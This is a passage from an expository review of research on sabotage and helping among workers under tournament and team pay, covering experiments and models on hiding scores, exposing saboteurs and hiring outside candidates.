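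Team pay also rewards people for overstating a teammate's work, whereas a tournament rewards understating a rival's. Corgnet and colleagues mention a 2017 experiment with auditors in which people on team pay could overstate their teammates' work at the experimenter's expense. An organizer who relies on team members to report one another's output may therefore stop the sabotage but pay for work that nobody did.

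### Will colleagues help one another?

An absence of sabotage is not enough where people need each other's knowledge or tools. Drago and Garvey (1993), in *Incentives for Helping on the Job*, modeled a worker who divides effort between their own task and a colleague's. The model depends on how far the two get in each other's way. Let d measure this interference, from 0, where a tiring day at one's own task makes helping no harder, to 1, where an hour of either is equally tiring. The cost of effort e and help h is

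e²/2 + h²/2 + d × e × h

A worker who gives no help will choose effort equal to b, so the first unit of help costs d × b. It brings in −c, the reward for a unit of the colleague's output. The worker therefore helps only if

−c > d × b

Absolute pay never meets this condition, because c is zero. Equal division of the group's output makes −c equal to b, so it produces some help whenever d is below 1. A mixture of the two can fail. Suppose a worker earns $6 for each unit she produces, plus $4 for each unit that either she or her colleague produces. Then b is $10 and −c is $4. If d is 0.5, she gives no help, because −c would have to exceed $5. The $4 share would have been enough without the piece rate.

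Economists have made different assumptions about d. Drago and Turnbull set it at 1, so workers care only about their total effort and put all of it into whichever task pays best. Adding any piece rate to a team bonus then eliminates help. Hideshi Itoh's 1992 model set d at 0, so workers don't mind giving the first unit of help, and even a small team reward gets some help from them. Itoh also argued that people with narrow, monotonous jobs may find helping a relief. In an earlier paper, he identified conditions under which an organizer gains by rewarding help even when it can measure each worker's own output. Bose, Pal and Sappington note in *Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (2008) that this result depends on workers disliking risk.

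Drago and Garvey tested their model on the Australian survey mentioned earlier, which covered non-supervisory employees at 23 workplaces in 1988. The survey went to 2,066 employees, and 839 returned usable answers. The main analysis covers 723 of them, in 82 workgroups. The survey asked respondents whether their fellow employees refused to let others use their equipment, tools or machinery, rather than how helpful they were themselves. Of the 723, 405 answered "never", 185 answered "seldom", and 133 reported refusals at least occasionally.

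The promotion prize was harder to measure. Drago and Garvey estimated what each person would earn given their schooling, tenure, occupation and similar traits, and treated any pay above that as winnings from past promotions. To get the expected prize, they multiplied the average winnings in a workgroup by the share of members who had any. In groups with longer-serving members, the estimated chance that colleagues never refused was 51.5% when the expected prize was about $30 a week. Raising the prize to $63 lowered that chance to 41.6%, or to 47.3% after accounting for the prize's interactions with task variety and with meetings between supervisors and staff.

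The evidence points to competition, rather than resentment of unequal pay, as the explanation. The spread of pay within a group did not by itself predict less help, and workers were absent less often where the prize was larger, which suggests that they were working harder for themselves. The measure of the prize is weak because unexplained pay may reflect skills that the survey did not record. The sample also overrepresented manufacturing, which employed 82% of respondents but 16% of Australian workers.

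The results for alternatives to promotion prizes were less clear. In the 1993 draft, piece rates were associated with more help among longer-serving employees, contrary to the one-period model. Drago and Garvey suggested that such colleagues trade favors. If help costs one worker $4 in time and earns the other $10, two workers who take turns each come out $6 ahead. In a tournament this trade is pointless, because equal help leaves the ranking unchanged. Sharing schemes were associated with less help where staff were newer, which Drago and Garvey attributed to free riding. In the published article, however, Drago and Garvey (1998) concluded that piece rates and profit sharing had little effect on helping, while promotion incentives consistently reduced it. The survey therefore supports dropping the promotion prize more strongly than it supports any particular replacement.

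In *Helpless in finance*, Brown and Heywood (2009) used a survey of finance employees and found that those on individual performance pay earned significantly more if they said they did not help co-workers, especially where the incentives were strongest. Those employees also earned more if co-workers helped them. It is uncertain how far these findings count against absolute pay, because Danilov, Irlenbusch and Harbring (2019), in *Helping under a Combination of Team and Tournament Incentives*, cite the same survey as evidence about relative rewards.

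### Equal pay for unequal contributions

Team pay can still provoke sabotage if the project's owner sets the bonuses late. Bose and colleagues modeled two workers on a project that either succeeds or fails. The owner cannot base pay on individual contributions, so each worker gets a bonus only if the project succeeds. Each can also make the other's work easier or harder, at no personal cost. If the owner fixes the bonuses before the workers choose whether to help or sabotage, both help as much as they can, because each wants the project to succeed, but if the owner sets the bonuses after that choice, both sabotage as much as they can.

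When two workers earn bonuses only if their shared project succeeds, the owner should offer the larger bonus to the worker with the lower cost of effort, because a given bonus raises that worker's contribution more. Suppose success is worth $900,000 and each worker's cost rises with the cube of the chance of success they contribute. The owner's best bonuses then add up to a third of the project's value, split in inverse proportion to each worker's cost of contributing a given chance of success. Two workers with equal costs get $150,000 each. If the project has a 60% chance of success, each worker can expect to earn $75,000 after the cost of effort.

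Now one worker, Ana, withholds findings from the other, Ben, which raises the cost of Ben's work by 50%. The owner shifts the bonuses to $180,000 for Ana and $120,000 for Ben. The chance of success drops to 55%, but Ana's expected gain rises to about $78,900. Ben has the same reason to obstruct Ana. Once both do it, the bonuses are equal again, the chance of success is 49%, and each worker's expected gain is only about $61,200. The owner's expected profit has fallen from $360,000 to $294,000.

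Promising equal bonuses removes the motive for sabotage. If Ana alone obstructs Ben, her bonus stays at $150,000 but the project becomes less likely to succeed, so her expected gain falls to about $66,700. The owner does not have to announce the bonus amount in advance and can still adjust it to the labor market, as long as both workers get the same. Bose and colleagues observe that laws and social norms on equal pay can make such a promise easier to keep.

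The drawback is that the owner can no longer pay the more productive worker more. In a July 2008 draft, Bose and colleagues proved that equal pay still raises the owner's profit whenever the ranges of the two workers' possible costs overlap. By December they described the case for equal pay more cautiously, as one where sabotage can do a lot of damage and the workers' natural abilities are not too far apart. An expert and a trainee might therefore need unequal bonuses, which the owner should fix before the work begins. Annual pay reviews set raises after the work is done, so a firm that uses them may be running something close to a tournament, even if it calls itself a team.

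### A team bonus alongside a prize

Many organizations pay for both team results and individual rank. The formula shows how such a mixture can go either way. In the experiment by Danilov and colleagues, each member of a team of three earned a team bonus of k for every unit the team produced, and the member with the highest output also won an individual bonus Δ. Luck could move each member's output by up to 30 units in either direction. One more unit of effort therefore raised the chance of winning by 1/60, and so did one unit of damage to both teammates. Per teammate, this gives

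c = Δ/120 − k

Help pays as long as Δ is less than 120 times k. Above that, sabotage pays.

Danilov and colleagues recruited 108 students in Cologne and gave each a team bonus of 0, 50 or 100 units of laboratory money, where 1,000 units were worth one euro. Each student chose a level of effort and a level of help for each of five sizes of individual bonus. Negative help meant sabotage. Fixed pay fell as the individual bonus rose, so the team's total from the two stayed the same. Students made these decisions only once, after more than an hour of practice. The table shows the average help given to each teammate.

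| Individual bonus | No team bonus: predicted | No team bonus: observed | Team bonus 50: predicted | Team bonus 50: observed | Team bonus 100: predicted | Team bonus 100: observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.2 | 6 | 6.0 | 12 | 10.8 |
| 3,000 | −3 | −3.8 | 3 | 3.7 | 9 | 10.1 |
| 6,000 | −6 | −5.0 | 0 | 1.5 | 6 | 5.6 |
| 9,000 | −9 | −6.0 | −3 | 0.6 | 3 | 1.6 |
| 12,000 | −12 | −9.5 | −6 | 0.0 | 0 | 0.0 |

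With no team bonus, 63% of participants sabotaged at least once and never helped, compared with 22% with a team bonus of 50 and 8% with a team bonus of 100. When the individual bonus was 12,000 and the team bonus was 50, self-interested participants would be expected to choose six units of sabotage per teammate, but on average there was none. Doubling the team bonus to 100 did not produce significantly more help or more output per unit of wages. A modest team bonus seems to prevent most of the sabotage that an individual bonus encourages.

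The prize did little good in this setting. With the larger team bonus, raising the individual bonus from 0 to 12,000 increased average effort from 17.1 to 28.9 units. But help almost disappeared, and since each unit of help had reached two teammates, output per member fell from about 38.7 units to 28.9. The costs that Danilov and colleagues chose for effort and help made a decline in output likely, and a prize could work better where colleagues are less able to help one another. Free riding was also weaker than in a real profit share, because the experimenter funded the larger team bonus instead of taking it from the members' own pay.

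A prize may reduce cooperation even where sabotage is impossible. Dutcher (2024), in *Do competitive bonuses ruin cooperation in heterogeneous teams*, cites Buser and Dreber's finding that people cooperate less after competing with each other. The results were similar when the prize was awarded at random, so the unequal reward may reduce cooperation more than the rivalry does.

### Teams that compete with other teams

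An organizer can try to counter free riding by having teams compete for a prize that the winners share, but this gives members a reason to sabotage the other team. Gürtler (2005), in *A Note on Sabotage in Collective Tournaments*, analyzed two teams of two, each with one more able and one less able member. Nobody sabotages a teammate, because that would take effort and lower their own chance of winning. Since two people split the prize, each gains half as much from winning as a lone winner would, which weakens the motive for both sabotage and effort.

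A numerical example from Gürtler shows why the rival team's weaker member is the better target. A team's output is the sum of the square roots of its members' contributions plus a constant times their product. If the members contribute 5 and 2, taking one unit from the stronger member lowers the sum of the square roots by 0.24 and the product from 10 to 8, while taking it from the weaker member lowers the sum by 0.41 and the product from 10 to 5. Able people are therefore less at risk of sabotage than in a contest between individuals, but weaker members make their own team more vulnerable to it.

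An organizer has more reason to prevent sabotage between teams when it owns both of them. Damage that a firm's staff do to another company doesn't hurt the firm itself, apart from any legal risk, but a firm that sets two of its own sales offices against each other loses whatever they destroy. It could pay both offices for their combined results, but then each employee would share the reward with twice as many people.

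## Does hiding rivals' identities and scores protect the strongest?

An organizer who wants to keep a single large prize can still control what contestants know. A saboteur who doesn't know rivals' names or scores cannot tell whom to attack, and contestants who don't know how many others are competing cannot be sure they have a rival at all. Hiding the saboteur's identity, however, protects the attacker. An organizer may therefore want to hide scores but expose saboteurs, which is difficult if everyone competes anonymously.

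### Why contestants avoid an early lead

In a hypothetical two-round contest, the highest total wins. After the first round, Ana has 59 units, and Ben and Carla have 50 each. All three produce the same amount in the second round, so we can ignore that output. Each also commits six units of sabotage.

If the organizer posts the scores, Ben and Carla each use all six of their sabotage units on Ana, who loses 12. Ana divides her six between the two of them, and each loses three. All three finish on 47, so Ana's nine extra units of work give her no advantage. If the organizer keeps the scores secret, nobody has a reason to prefer one target to the other, so each contestant splits the six units evenly. Everyone loses six, and Ana wins by 53 to 44.

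The contestants commit 18 units of sabotage with or without secrecy. Secrecy only spreads it out, and the benefit to the organizer comes from the first round. If Ana expects an attack to wipe out her lead, she has no reason to build one, and the organizer loses nine units of work. In the model in *Sabotage in dynamischen Turnieren* (Gürtler and Münster, 2009), this effect is so strong that contestants who start level do no productive work in the first round. They don't sabotage one another in that round either. If some contestants are abler from the start, the early attacks may fall on an underdog, contrary to the predictions of single-round models.

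Gürtler, Münster and Nieken (2013) showed in *Information Policy in Tournaments with Sabotage* that concealing interim results solves the problem in theory, and then tested this in an experiment. According to *Gender Differences in Sabotage* (Dato and Nieken, 2018), the experiment used contests of three people, who could choose whether to sabotage but not how much. Participants put in more productive effort when the interim results stayed secret. The theory predicts this increase, which can occur without any drop in sabotage.

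Hiding rivals' identities and scores helps only in a narrow range of contests. With two contestants, each has only one possible target, so secrecy cannot redirect an attack. A single-round contest has no early lead to hide, although contestants may still know who is likely to win.

### Do attacks really fall on the strongest?

Harbring, Irlenbusch and colleagues tested this with 90 students in Bonn in *Sabotage in Asymmetric Contests* (2004), which appeared in 2007 as *Sabotage in Corporate Contests*. Groups of three stayed together for 30 rounds. In each round, contestants first decided whether to raise each rival's cost of effort, choosing separately for each one. Everyone then saw the resulting costs and chose an effort level. A wheel of fortune picked the winner, with chances proportional to effort. The winner received 1,500 talers and the other two 500 each.

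Some contestants were "favorites", and others were "underdogs" whose effort cost 40% more. Two attacks also raised a contestant's costs by 40%, so a favorite attacked by both rivals faced the same costs as an underdog nobody had attacked. Players who cared only about money should have attacked both rivals in every round, but most groups attacked far less.

In groups with one favorite and two underdogs, contestants took 74% of their opportunities to sabotage the favorite and 58% of those to sabotage an underdog. The theory predicts a gap like this, but much of it arose because the favorite attacked the underdogs only half the time. The underdogs attacked each other almost as often (67%) as they attacked the favorite, and that difference could be chance. The favorite still won 43% of the rounds, compared with 28% for each underdog. Favorites were safer in groups with two of them, where the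 underdog took only 50% of its opportunities to attack a favorite.

Evidence from sport is similar. *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) lists a football study by Deutscher, Frick, Gürtler and Prinz (2013) among the work showing that sabotage targets the ablest or best-performing contestant. But a football match, like the judo bouts mentioned earlier, has only two sides, so neither sport shows whom people would sabotage if they had several rivals. Sport also can't show what secrecy would do because, as Dato and Nieken observe, athletes can usually see how they are doing against one another.

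### Ranks with no prize attached

Hiding scores has a drawback if people work harder when they can compare themselves with others. Charness, Masclet and Villeval (2013), in *The Dark Side of Competition for Status*, measured the benefit and the harm of showing ranks. Their 585 participants, students in Rennes and Lyon, spent ten two-minute rounds decoding numbers into letters. They earned a flat wage of one euro per round and could read a magazine instead of working. The computer formed new groups of three for every round.

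Participants who saw only their own score averaged 23.15 correct answers. When everyone in the group could see all three scores, the average rose to 28.84, although rank earned them no money. In another version, participants saw the ranks and could then pay five cents for each point they took off a rival's score. The victim lost no money, but 35% of participants did this at least once in the ten rounds. In any one round only 7% did so, and they spent a fifth of that round's wage on average.

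Contestants in second place attacked the leader, but those in last place attacked the person in second. When rank itself is the reward, it is useful to attack whoever ranks one place above. The strongest contestant therefore has less to fear than in a contest with a single prize, and middling contestants have more.

When sabotage was possible, average output fell from 28.84 to 25.09 correct answers. Most of the drop came from people doing less work, as they averaged only 25.51 correct answers before losses to sabotage were subtracted. Victims cut their effort in later rounds, and participants who never sabotaged anyone also had lower output. Charness and colleagues attribute this to the discouraging effect of working in a hostile environment.

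Judging by the figures, this organizer probably should not have hidden the ranks. With ranks visible and sabotage possible, output was about two units higher than when participants saw only their own scores. But that difference is too small to build a policy on, and Charness and colleagues consider the benefit of ranks almost entirely lost once sabotage is possible. They also did not test a version in which participants could sabotage one another without seeing the ranks.

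The way an organizer displays ranks also matters. In some sessions, the screen showed a gold medal for the best performer and a donkey hat for the worst. The share of participants who sabotaged at least once rose to 51%, and the symbols slightly reduced effort. An organizer who doesn't want to hide ranks can still leave out symbols like these.

Charness and colleagues also tested partial secrecy in an extra version with medals, where participants saw each rival's score with a random error of up to two points in either direction. In any one round, 17.5% of them paid for sabotage, compared with 13.75% when the scores were exact. Over a whole session, 50% paid for it at least once, compared with 51% with exact scores. The amount of sabotage did not differ significantly either. Charness and colleagues suggest that uncertainty may have discouraged some participants while leading others to buy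 extra sabotage to be sure of overtaking, so that the two effects canceled out. With scores in the twenties, though, an error of two points often leaves the ranking easy to guess, so the result is weak evidence about hiding scores completely.

### Guessing the score and fearing the worst

Dato and Nieken hid rivals' scores completely from some of the 384 students in their two-person contests. Each student spent five minutes encoding words as numbers and then chose how many points, up to 70, to take off the rival's score. The other students learned the rival's score before making this choice. The winner received 300 talers (15 euros) and the loser 120 (6 euros). The students played five rounds, each against a new rival.

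In sessions that mixed men and women, men chose 23.4 points of sabotage on average when the rival's score was hidden and 30.2 when it was visible. Women chose 12.6 and 14.4, respectively. The increase for men was not statistically significant, but with only 48 people per version, the comparison could easily have missed a real effect.

Participants who knew they were within ten points of their rival chose about ten points more sabotage. Those who only believed the contest was close showed no clear increase. Hiding scores may therefore help most in close contests, where a little sabotage can change the winner. It might backfire in lopsided contests, because a contestant who would have given up may think they can still win.

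Participants may still be able to estimate rivals' scores when those scores are hidden. Dato and Nieken paid participants for accurate guesses about their rivals' scores, and on average the guesses were very close to the truth. Individual guesses may have been far off, but people who have just done a task have a fair idea of how well a typical rival can do it.

Their guesses about sabotage were less accurate. When scores were hidden, men expected to lose 29 points to sabotage and women 18, five or six more than each group chose to inflict. Participants who expected more sabotage also committed more. In another version of the experiment, Dato and Nieken showed participants how much sabotage people in their rival's position had chosen in earlier sessions. Men and women then expected similar amounts, and the gap between their own choices disappeared. People may sabotage partly because they overestimate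 how much others do it, and an organizer who keeps everything secret leaves that mistake uncorrected. Dato and Nieken warn that people who want to sabotage may instead claim to expect it as an excuse.

### Hiding how many are competing

Stäbler studied a different kind of secrecy, in which contestants know who might compete but not how many actually do. A firm may know every company able to bid for a contract without knowing which of them will bid. In Stäbler's model,

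performance = own effort / (1 + total sabotage received)

A contestant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's performance. Effort and sabotage both cost one unit of money per unit. If m contestants compete for a prize W, with m at least two, and everyone knows m, then each chooses

effort = W × (m − 1)/m² and sabotage = W/m² − 1/(m − 1)

For a prize of 200, two contestants each put in 50 units of effort and 49 of sabotage, so each one's performance is 50/(1 + 49), or 1. Five contestants each put in 32 units of effort and 7.75 of sabotage. Each receives 31 units of sabotage from the other four, so performance is again 32/(1 + 31), or 1. A contestant who knows that nobody else has entered wins automatically and does nothing.

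Now suppose there are three potential contestants, each with a 25% chance of entering. Someone who has entered faces no rivals with a probability of 0.75², or 56%, one rival with a probability of 37.5%, and two with a probability of 6.25%. If the organizer hides the number, the best effort is the average of what the contestant would choose in each case:

0.375 × 50 + 0.0625 × 44.4 = 21.5

When the organizer hides the number of contestants, average effort is the same as when they announce it, and average sabotage is almost the same, but the effort is distributed differently. A contestant who is alone, and so has nobody to sabotage them, produces 21.5 units when the number is hidden and nothing when it is announced.

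Stäbler tested the model with 195 people, in groups of three or five potential contestants who each had a 25% or 75% chance of entering. Depending on the group size and entry chance, a contestant had a 56%, 32%, 6% or 0.4% chance of being alone. The prize was 18 euros, and the group's total performance also determined a donation to charity, so that sabotage destroyed something of value. For 15 rounds, participants chose effort and sabotage separately for each possible number of contestants. For the next 15, they chose one level of each that applied whatever the number. They then played five more rounds with separate choices.

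Hiding the number raised group performance by around 30% across the three conditions where the chance of being alone was at least 6%. Taken separately, the increase was statistically significant in the two conditions with groups of three but not in the one with groups of five. In the groups of three with a 6% chance, the increase was no longer significant in further checks. Hiding the number made no difference where the chance was 0.4%. Average sabotage rose slightly when the number was hidden and the chance of being alone was 56%, but hardly changed in the other conditions.

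The gain came almost entirely from contestants who had no rivals. It was smaller than predicted, partly because contestants who knew they were alone still did some work for the charity. When two or more competed, secrecy produced no significant improvement. The policy therefore suits an organizer who sometimes attracts only one entrant, but not one running a promotion with four known candidates. The result also doesn't show that secrecy protects the strongest, since Stäbler's contestants were all equally able.

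Hiding the number of contestants could also do harm. Stäbler assumed that sabotage doesn't affect people who stay out of the contest. But in a workplace, someone who withholds information from every possible applicant also hurts colleagues who never applied. A contestant who doesn't know they are the only applicant will do this even though they have no rival to beat.

When Stäbler compared group sizes, effort and sabotage per person both fell as the known number of contestants rose, as the model predicts. But sabotage was below the prediction in groups of two and above it in groups of three, four and five. Each contestant in a larger group also has more attackers, so the excess sabotage from each of them adds up. Stäbler suggests that people may enjoy beating many rivals more than beating one, or may enjoy doing harm. Participants who were more spiteful in a separate task did sabotage more.

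### Exposing the saboteur

In the experiment by Harbring and colleagues, a contestant who was sabotaged once could not tell which rival was responsible. The researchers repeated the contests with another 90 students and revealed who had sabotaged whom. The table shows how often each type of contestant sabotaged each type of rival when they had the opportunity.

| Group | Attacker and target | Saboteur hidden | Saboteur revealed |
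|---|---|---|---|
| Three equals | One another | 48.0% | 54.4% |
| Two favorites, one underdog | Favorite attacks favorite | 61.2% | 41.8% |
| Two favorites, one underdog | Favorite attacks underdog | 54.5% | 36.3% |
| Two favorites, one underdog | Underdog attacks favorite | 49.5% | 43.2% |
| One favorite, two underdogs | Underdog attacks favorite | 73.7% | 55.7% |
| One favorite, two underdogs | Underdog attacks underdog | 66.8% | 41.8% |
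| One favorite, two underdogs | Favorite attacks underdog | 49.8% | 60.7% |

Exposing saboteurs reduced sabotage overall in both kinds of mixed group but not among equals. It cut attacks on a lone favorite from 74% to 56%, a clearer reduction than hiding or blurring scores achieved in the experiments above. This was partly because victims were less likely to retaliate against the wrong person. In groups with two favorites, a favorite who had been attacked once sabotaged both rivals 46% of the time without knowing who was responsible, but only 21% of the time when the attacker was known. Exposure still has a drawback, because victims did retaliate against the rival responsible.

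This remedy doesn't require real names, because a victim can identify and respond to an attacker who keeps the same pseudonym. The students in Bonn knew their rivals only as blue, red and yellow, but those labels stayed the same for 30 rounds, which was enough to make a saboteur accountable to the victim. The drawback is that lasting labels also let rivals learn who is strong. Even with exposure, the underdogs attacked the favorite significantly more often than they attacked each other. If the organizer gives everyone a new label each round, contestants can't track either the strongest rival or a saboteur from one round to the next.

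Familiarity may restrain people in other ways. In *An Experimental Test of Sabotage in Tournaments*, Vandegrift and Yavas (2010) found that contestants chose sabotage less often when they faced the same rival throughout than when they met a new one each time. Performance was also lower with the same rival, because the less able participants did poorly. In the experiment by Charness and colleagues, participants knew which school their rivals attended and sabotaged less when everyone in the group came from the same school. Hiding identities would keep people from targeting a particular rival, but it would also remove that restraint.

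### What contestants already know

An organizer can hide only what contestants cannot find out on their own. Harbring and colleagues point out that people who have worked together for some time may know one another's abilities better than their superiors do. In an office of ten, a manager who stops circulating the monthly sales figures may hide very little. Secrecy is more likely to work when contestants are in separate places and have contact only through the organizer, as in a design competition with entries from several countries.

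Past results are also hard to hide. Charness and colleagues gave participants new rivals in every round but showed them how often each rival had come first or last. Participants sabotaged less when their rivals had often come last, so past records can guide sabotage just as current scores do. An organizer who hides this year's scores but publishes past winners still leaves the strongest contestants exposed to sabotage.

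Private feedback is a compromise that tells contestants how they are doing without telling them whom to attack. In one version of the experiment by Charness and colleagues, participants saw only their own scores. They did no work at all in 7.8% of rounds, compared with 0.6% when everyone could see the ranks. That loss of effort might be smaller in a contest with a prize, where people already have a reason to work. In the experiment by Dato and Nieken, where winning was worth an extra nine euros, telling participants their rivals' scores did not raise their performance in later rounds. Dato and Nieken suggest that the possibility of sabotage may have canceled the benefit of this feedback, as it largely did in the experiment by Charness and colleagues.

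## Do outside candidates and larger fields weaken sabotage?

Colleagues who work side by side usually know who their rivals are, whatever the organizer hides, but the organizer can add rivals they cannot sabotage. Suppose a firm advertises a manager's job both inside and outside the company. A clerk who ruins a colleague's report gets ahead of that colleague but not of applicants from other companies, whereas working harder improves the clerk's chances against both. Chen (2005), in *External Recruitment as an Incentive Device*, used this difference to argue that where promotion depends on relative performance, outside hiring lowers the return to sabotage compared with the return to effort, and so can improve incentives as well as bring in talent. This countered the usual view that outside hiring reduces effort among a firm's own staff.

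### How much is it worth to harm one rival?

Suppose n equally able contestants compete for one prize, and the highest output wins. Only the differences between outputs matter, so a contestant who produces one more unit gains as much as if every rival had produced one unit less. The rivals are all alike, so each accounts for an equal share of that gain. Taking one unit off a single rival is therefore worth

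1/(n − 1)

of a unit of effort. With two insiders and nobody else, this is 1, and sabotage pays as well as work. If one equally able outsider joins them, n is 3, and harming the only rival within reach is worth half as much as working.

In the earlier example with a $6,000 prize gap, an hour of obstruction was worth $60. Suppose an hour of work is also worth $60 when only two insiders compete. The table shows what happens as outsiders join, assuming everyone is equally able and luck follows a bell curve.

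| Contestants | Value of an hour of effort | Value of an hour of sabotage against the other insider |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | $60 | $60 |
| 3 | $60 | $30 |
| 4 | $55 | $18 |
| 5 | $49 | $12 |
| 10 | $33 | $4 |

The first hour of obstruction cost $40 in that example, so a single outsider is enough to stop it. Adding the outsider also doesn't reduce the contestants' effort. Each insider's chance of winning drops from a half to a third, but the chance that a little extra work will decide the result stays the same. Effort starts to fall only when a fourth contestant joins.

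An outside candidate reduces sabotage only if they are a serious contender. If the outsider has almost no chance, the two insiders are still mainly competing with each other, and each gains nearly as much from sabotage as before. If the outsider is almost certain to win, the insiders have little reason to sabotage each other but also little reason to work.

An outside candidate can come from another part of the same company. Amegashie repeats Lazear's observation that AT&T, before its break-up, usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries rather than from head office. Sabotage seemed more common among rivals at head office than among rivals in different subsidiaries. This is only one company, and AT&T may have had other reasons for choosing subsidiary heads, since running a subsidiary is good practice for running the whole firm.

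Chen also saw a use for outside candidates even without sabotage. Insiders who know that one of them will get the job can agree, perhaps tacitly, not to work very hard. An outsider who is not part of the agreement can then win the job.

### Everyone else gains from a rival's fall

Konrad (2000), in *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests*, reached a similar result for lobbying, where a contestant may be able to sabotage every rival. Suppose ten equally strong firms want the same license, and one spreads a damaging story about another. The saboteur gains only a ninth of the victim's lost chance of winning, which is 1/(n − 1) again, and the eight firms that did nothing gain the rest. A firm that improves its own case keeps the whole benefit. Konrad concluded that sabotage is a "small number" phenomenon, and Amegashie later found in a two-stage model that it disappears once there are enough contestants.

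But a larger field of insiders also contains more potential saboteurs, and whether each contestant is any safer depends on what limits sabotage. Suppose a contest grows from two insiders to three, and each further unit of sabotage takes more effort in proportion to the amount already done. If the limit is the saboteur's total time, each contestant does and suffers half as much sabotage as before. But if each victim requires a separate scheme, with effort that rises separately, each saboteur does half as much as before to each of two rivals. Every contestant then has two attackers instead of one, so the total damage to each is unchanged. Outsiders add competition without adding attackers, as long as they cannot sabotage the insiders either.

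### When more rivals make no difference

Both arguments assume that a saboteur harms one rival at a time. Some sabotage harms all rivals at once, such as corrupting a database that the whole department uses. Taking one unit off every rival's output helps the saboteur as much as one more unit of their own effort, however many rivals there are. Harbring and Irlenbusch tested a contest with this kind of sabotage in *How many winners are good to have?* (2008). Their model predicted that the number of contestants would affect neither effort nor sabotage, and in the experiment it had virtually no effect on either. This result is not evidence against Konrad's argument, which concerns sabotage aimed at particular rivals, but it does show that a larger field does not reduce every kind of sabotage.

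Adding contestants can even lower output in this case. In Harbring and Irlenbusch's three-person model, with a prize gap of 96, each contestant loses 8 units of output to each of two saboteurs and is left with 12. With a fourth contestant and the same costs, everyone would choose the same effort and sabotage but face three saboteurs, so average output would fall to 4. With five contestants, it would be −4. Stäbler, whose participants sabotaged more than predicted in groups of three or more, also advises caution about enlarging the field.

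Outsiders still help against sabotage that harms every insider, because it doesn't harm them, but the organizer may need many of them. In a department of ten, adding one outsider lowers the value of such sabotage from one unit of effort to nine-tenths of a unit. Halving it would take nine outsiders.

Insiders can sometimes sabotage outside candidates too. An insider may know someone on the hiring panel, or pass on a rumor about an applicant from the same industry. The National Cash Register salesmen obstructed competitors they had never shared an office with.

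### Discouraged insiders

Outside candidates make insiders less likely to be promoted. Chan (1996), in *External Recruitment versus Internal Promotion*, argued that this weakens insiders' incentive to work. The firm can respond with a bigger prize, but Chan expected office politics to limit its size. In the table above, with ten contestants, the prize gap would have to rise from $6,000 to about $11,000 to make an hour of work worth $60 again. If only two of the ten were insiders, an hour spent harming the other insider would still be worth less than $7, so the larger prize would probably cause little sabotage. Chan's worry is more serious when most contestants are insiders. If nine of the ten were insiders and a single act could harm all of the saboteur's colleagues, an hour of sabotage would be worth $53.

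Chan instead proposes giving insiders a head start, so that an outsider gets the job only by being clearly better. This protects effort but restores some of the reward for sabotage, because the insiders become each other's main rivals again. Suppose two insiders and one outsider have equal ability, and the outsider must win by a margin equal to one standard deviation of luck. The head start raises the value of an hour of effort from $60 to about $64, and the value of an hour of sabotage from $30 to $48. Since the first hour costs $40, sabotage becomes worthwhile again. A firm that fears sabotage should therefore give its insiders a smaller advantage than a firm that only wants them to work.

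### Outsiders in an uneven field

Outside candidates can discourage some workers and motivate others. Kräkel, Szech and von Bieberstein (2014), in *Externalities in Recruiting*, modeled a firm whose workers know they differ in ability. When everybody can guess who will be promoted, the weaker workers have little hope and the strongest can take it easy. A strong outsider may lead the weaker workers to give up entirely but forces the strongest insider to work.

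In the model, a contestant's chance of winning equals their share of everyone's effort. Suppose the prize is worth 100, and a unit of effort costs the able worker 1 and the weaker worker 5. If only these two compete, the able worker chooses 13.9 units of effort and the weaker one 2.8, for a total of 16.7. Now suppose the firm admits an outsider as able as its better worker. The weaker worker drops out, and the able one raises effort to 25 units. The firm gets nothing from the outsider's effort, but it still gains because its own workers' total effort rises from 16.7 to 25 units.

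The gain depends on a large difference in ability. If a unit of effort costs the weaker worker 2.5 instead of 5, the two insiders alone produce 28.6 units. The outsider again drives the weaker worker out and leaves the firm with 25, so the firm does better with a closed contest. For a firm with one worker of each type and one able outsider, admitting the outsider benefits the firm only if effort costs the weaker worker more than three times as much as the able one.

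Kräkel and colleagues also considered outsiders who work for a competitor. The chance of a better job makes them work harder where they are, which strengthens the competitor at no cost to it. The firm should then admit outsiders less often, and never if the competitor has at least as many able workers as the firm. Consistent with this, a study they cite of 653 Spanish firms found more internal promotion where product markets were more competitive.

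The model leaves out sabotage, but adding it would probably strengthen the case for outsiders in a firm like this one. Once the weaker worker has given up, the able insider gains nothing by sabotaging that worker, and the only serious rival is outside the firm.

In *Performance Responses to Competition across Skill-Levels in Rank Order Tournaments*, Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti report field evidence on effort from 755 contests to develop software algorithms, to which 2,775 contestants were assigned at random. Most contestants performed worse when they faced more competitors, as Chan's argument would suggest, but the most skilled performed better. Opening a contest may therefore do little harm if the organizer mainly needs one excellent entry, but it could do a lot if the organizer needs good work from everybody.

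### What firms do

Firms favor insiders when filling vacancies, especially senior ones, according to economist Jed DeVaro's review *Internal hiring or external recruitment?* in IZA World of Labor. In Swedish data, internal promotions and transfers filled 43% of positions at the lowest of five job levels and 88% at the highest. Of 1,035 changes of chief executive at large American firms between 1974 and 1995, 187 (18%) brought in an outsider.

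Firms also seem to give insiders the head start that Chan described. People hired from outside tend to be older, more experienced and better educated than those promoted from within, which suggests that outsiders have to be clearly better to get the job. *External Recruitment and Intrafirm Mobility* (Chan, 2006) tested this further with personnel records from an American financial company. If outsiders are held to a higher standard, those who are hired should go on to do better than the insiders promoted alongside them. They did win more promotions afterwards, although the difference shrank at higher levels. DeVaro points out that the records leave out the time outside hires had spent at the same level in their previous jobs, so they may have won promotion sooner because they had more experience.

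These studies show whom firms hire but don't measure sabotage, and a firm may prefer insiders because it knows them better or because they know its business. Firms also rarely switch abruptly between hiring policies, so researchers have had no clean before-and-after comparison. Still, the pattern fits poorly with Chen's argument. The prize gap is usually widest at the top, so sabotage should benefit managers most there, and outsiders should be most useful. Yet firms use outsiders least at that level. Either sabotage among senior managers is a smaller problem than the theory suggests, or firms consider a bad appointment at the top a greater danger.

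Outside applicants may also be stronger than the simple models assume. According to DeVaro, most already have the job title the insider hopes to reach. Insiders then compete against people a level above them, which discourages effort more than competing against equally able outsiders would.

### Closer races, more fouls

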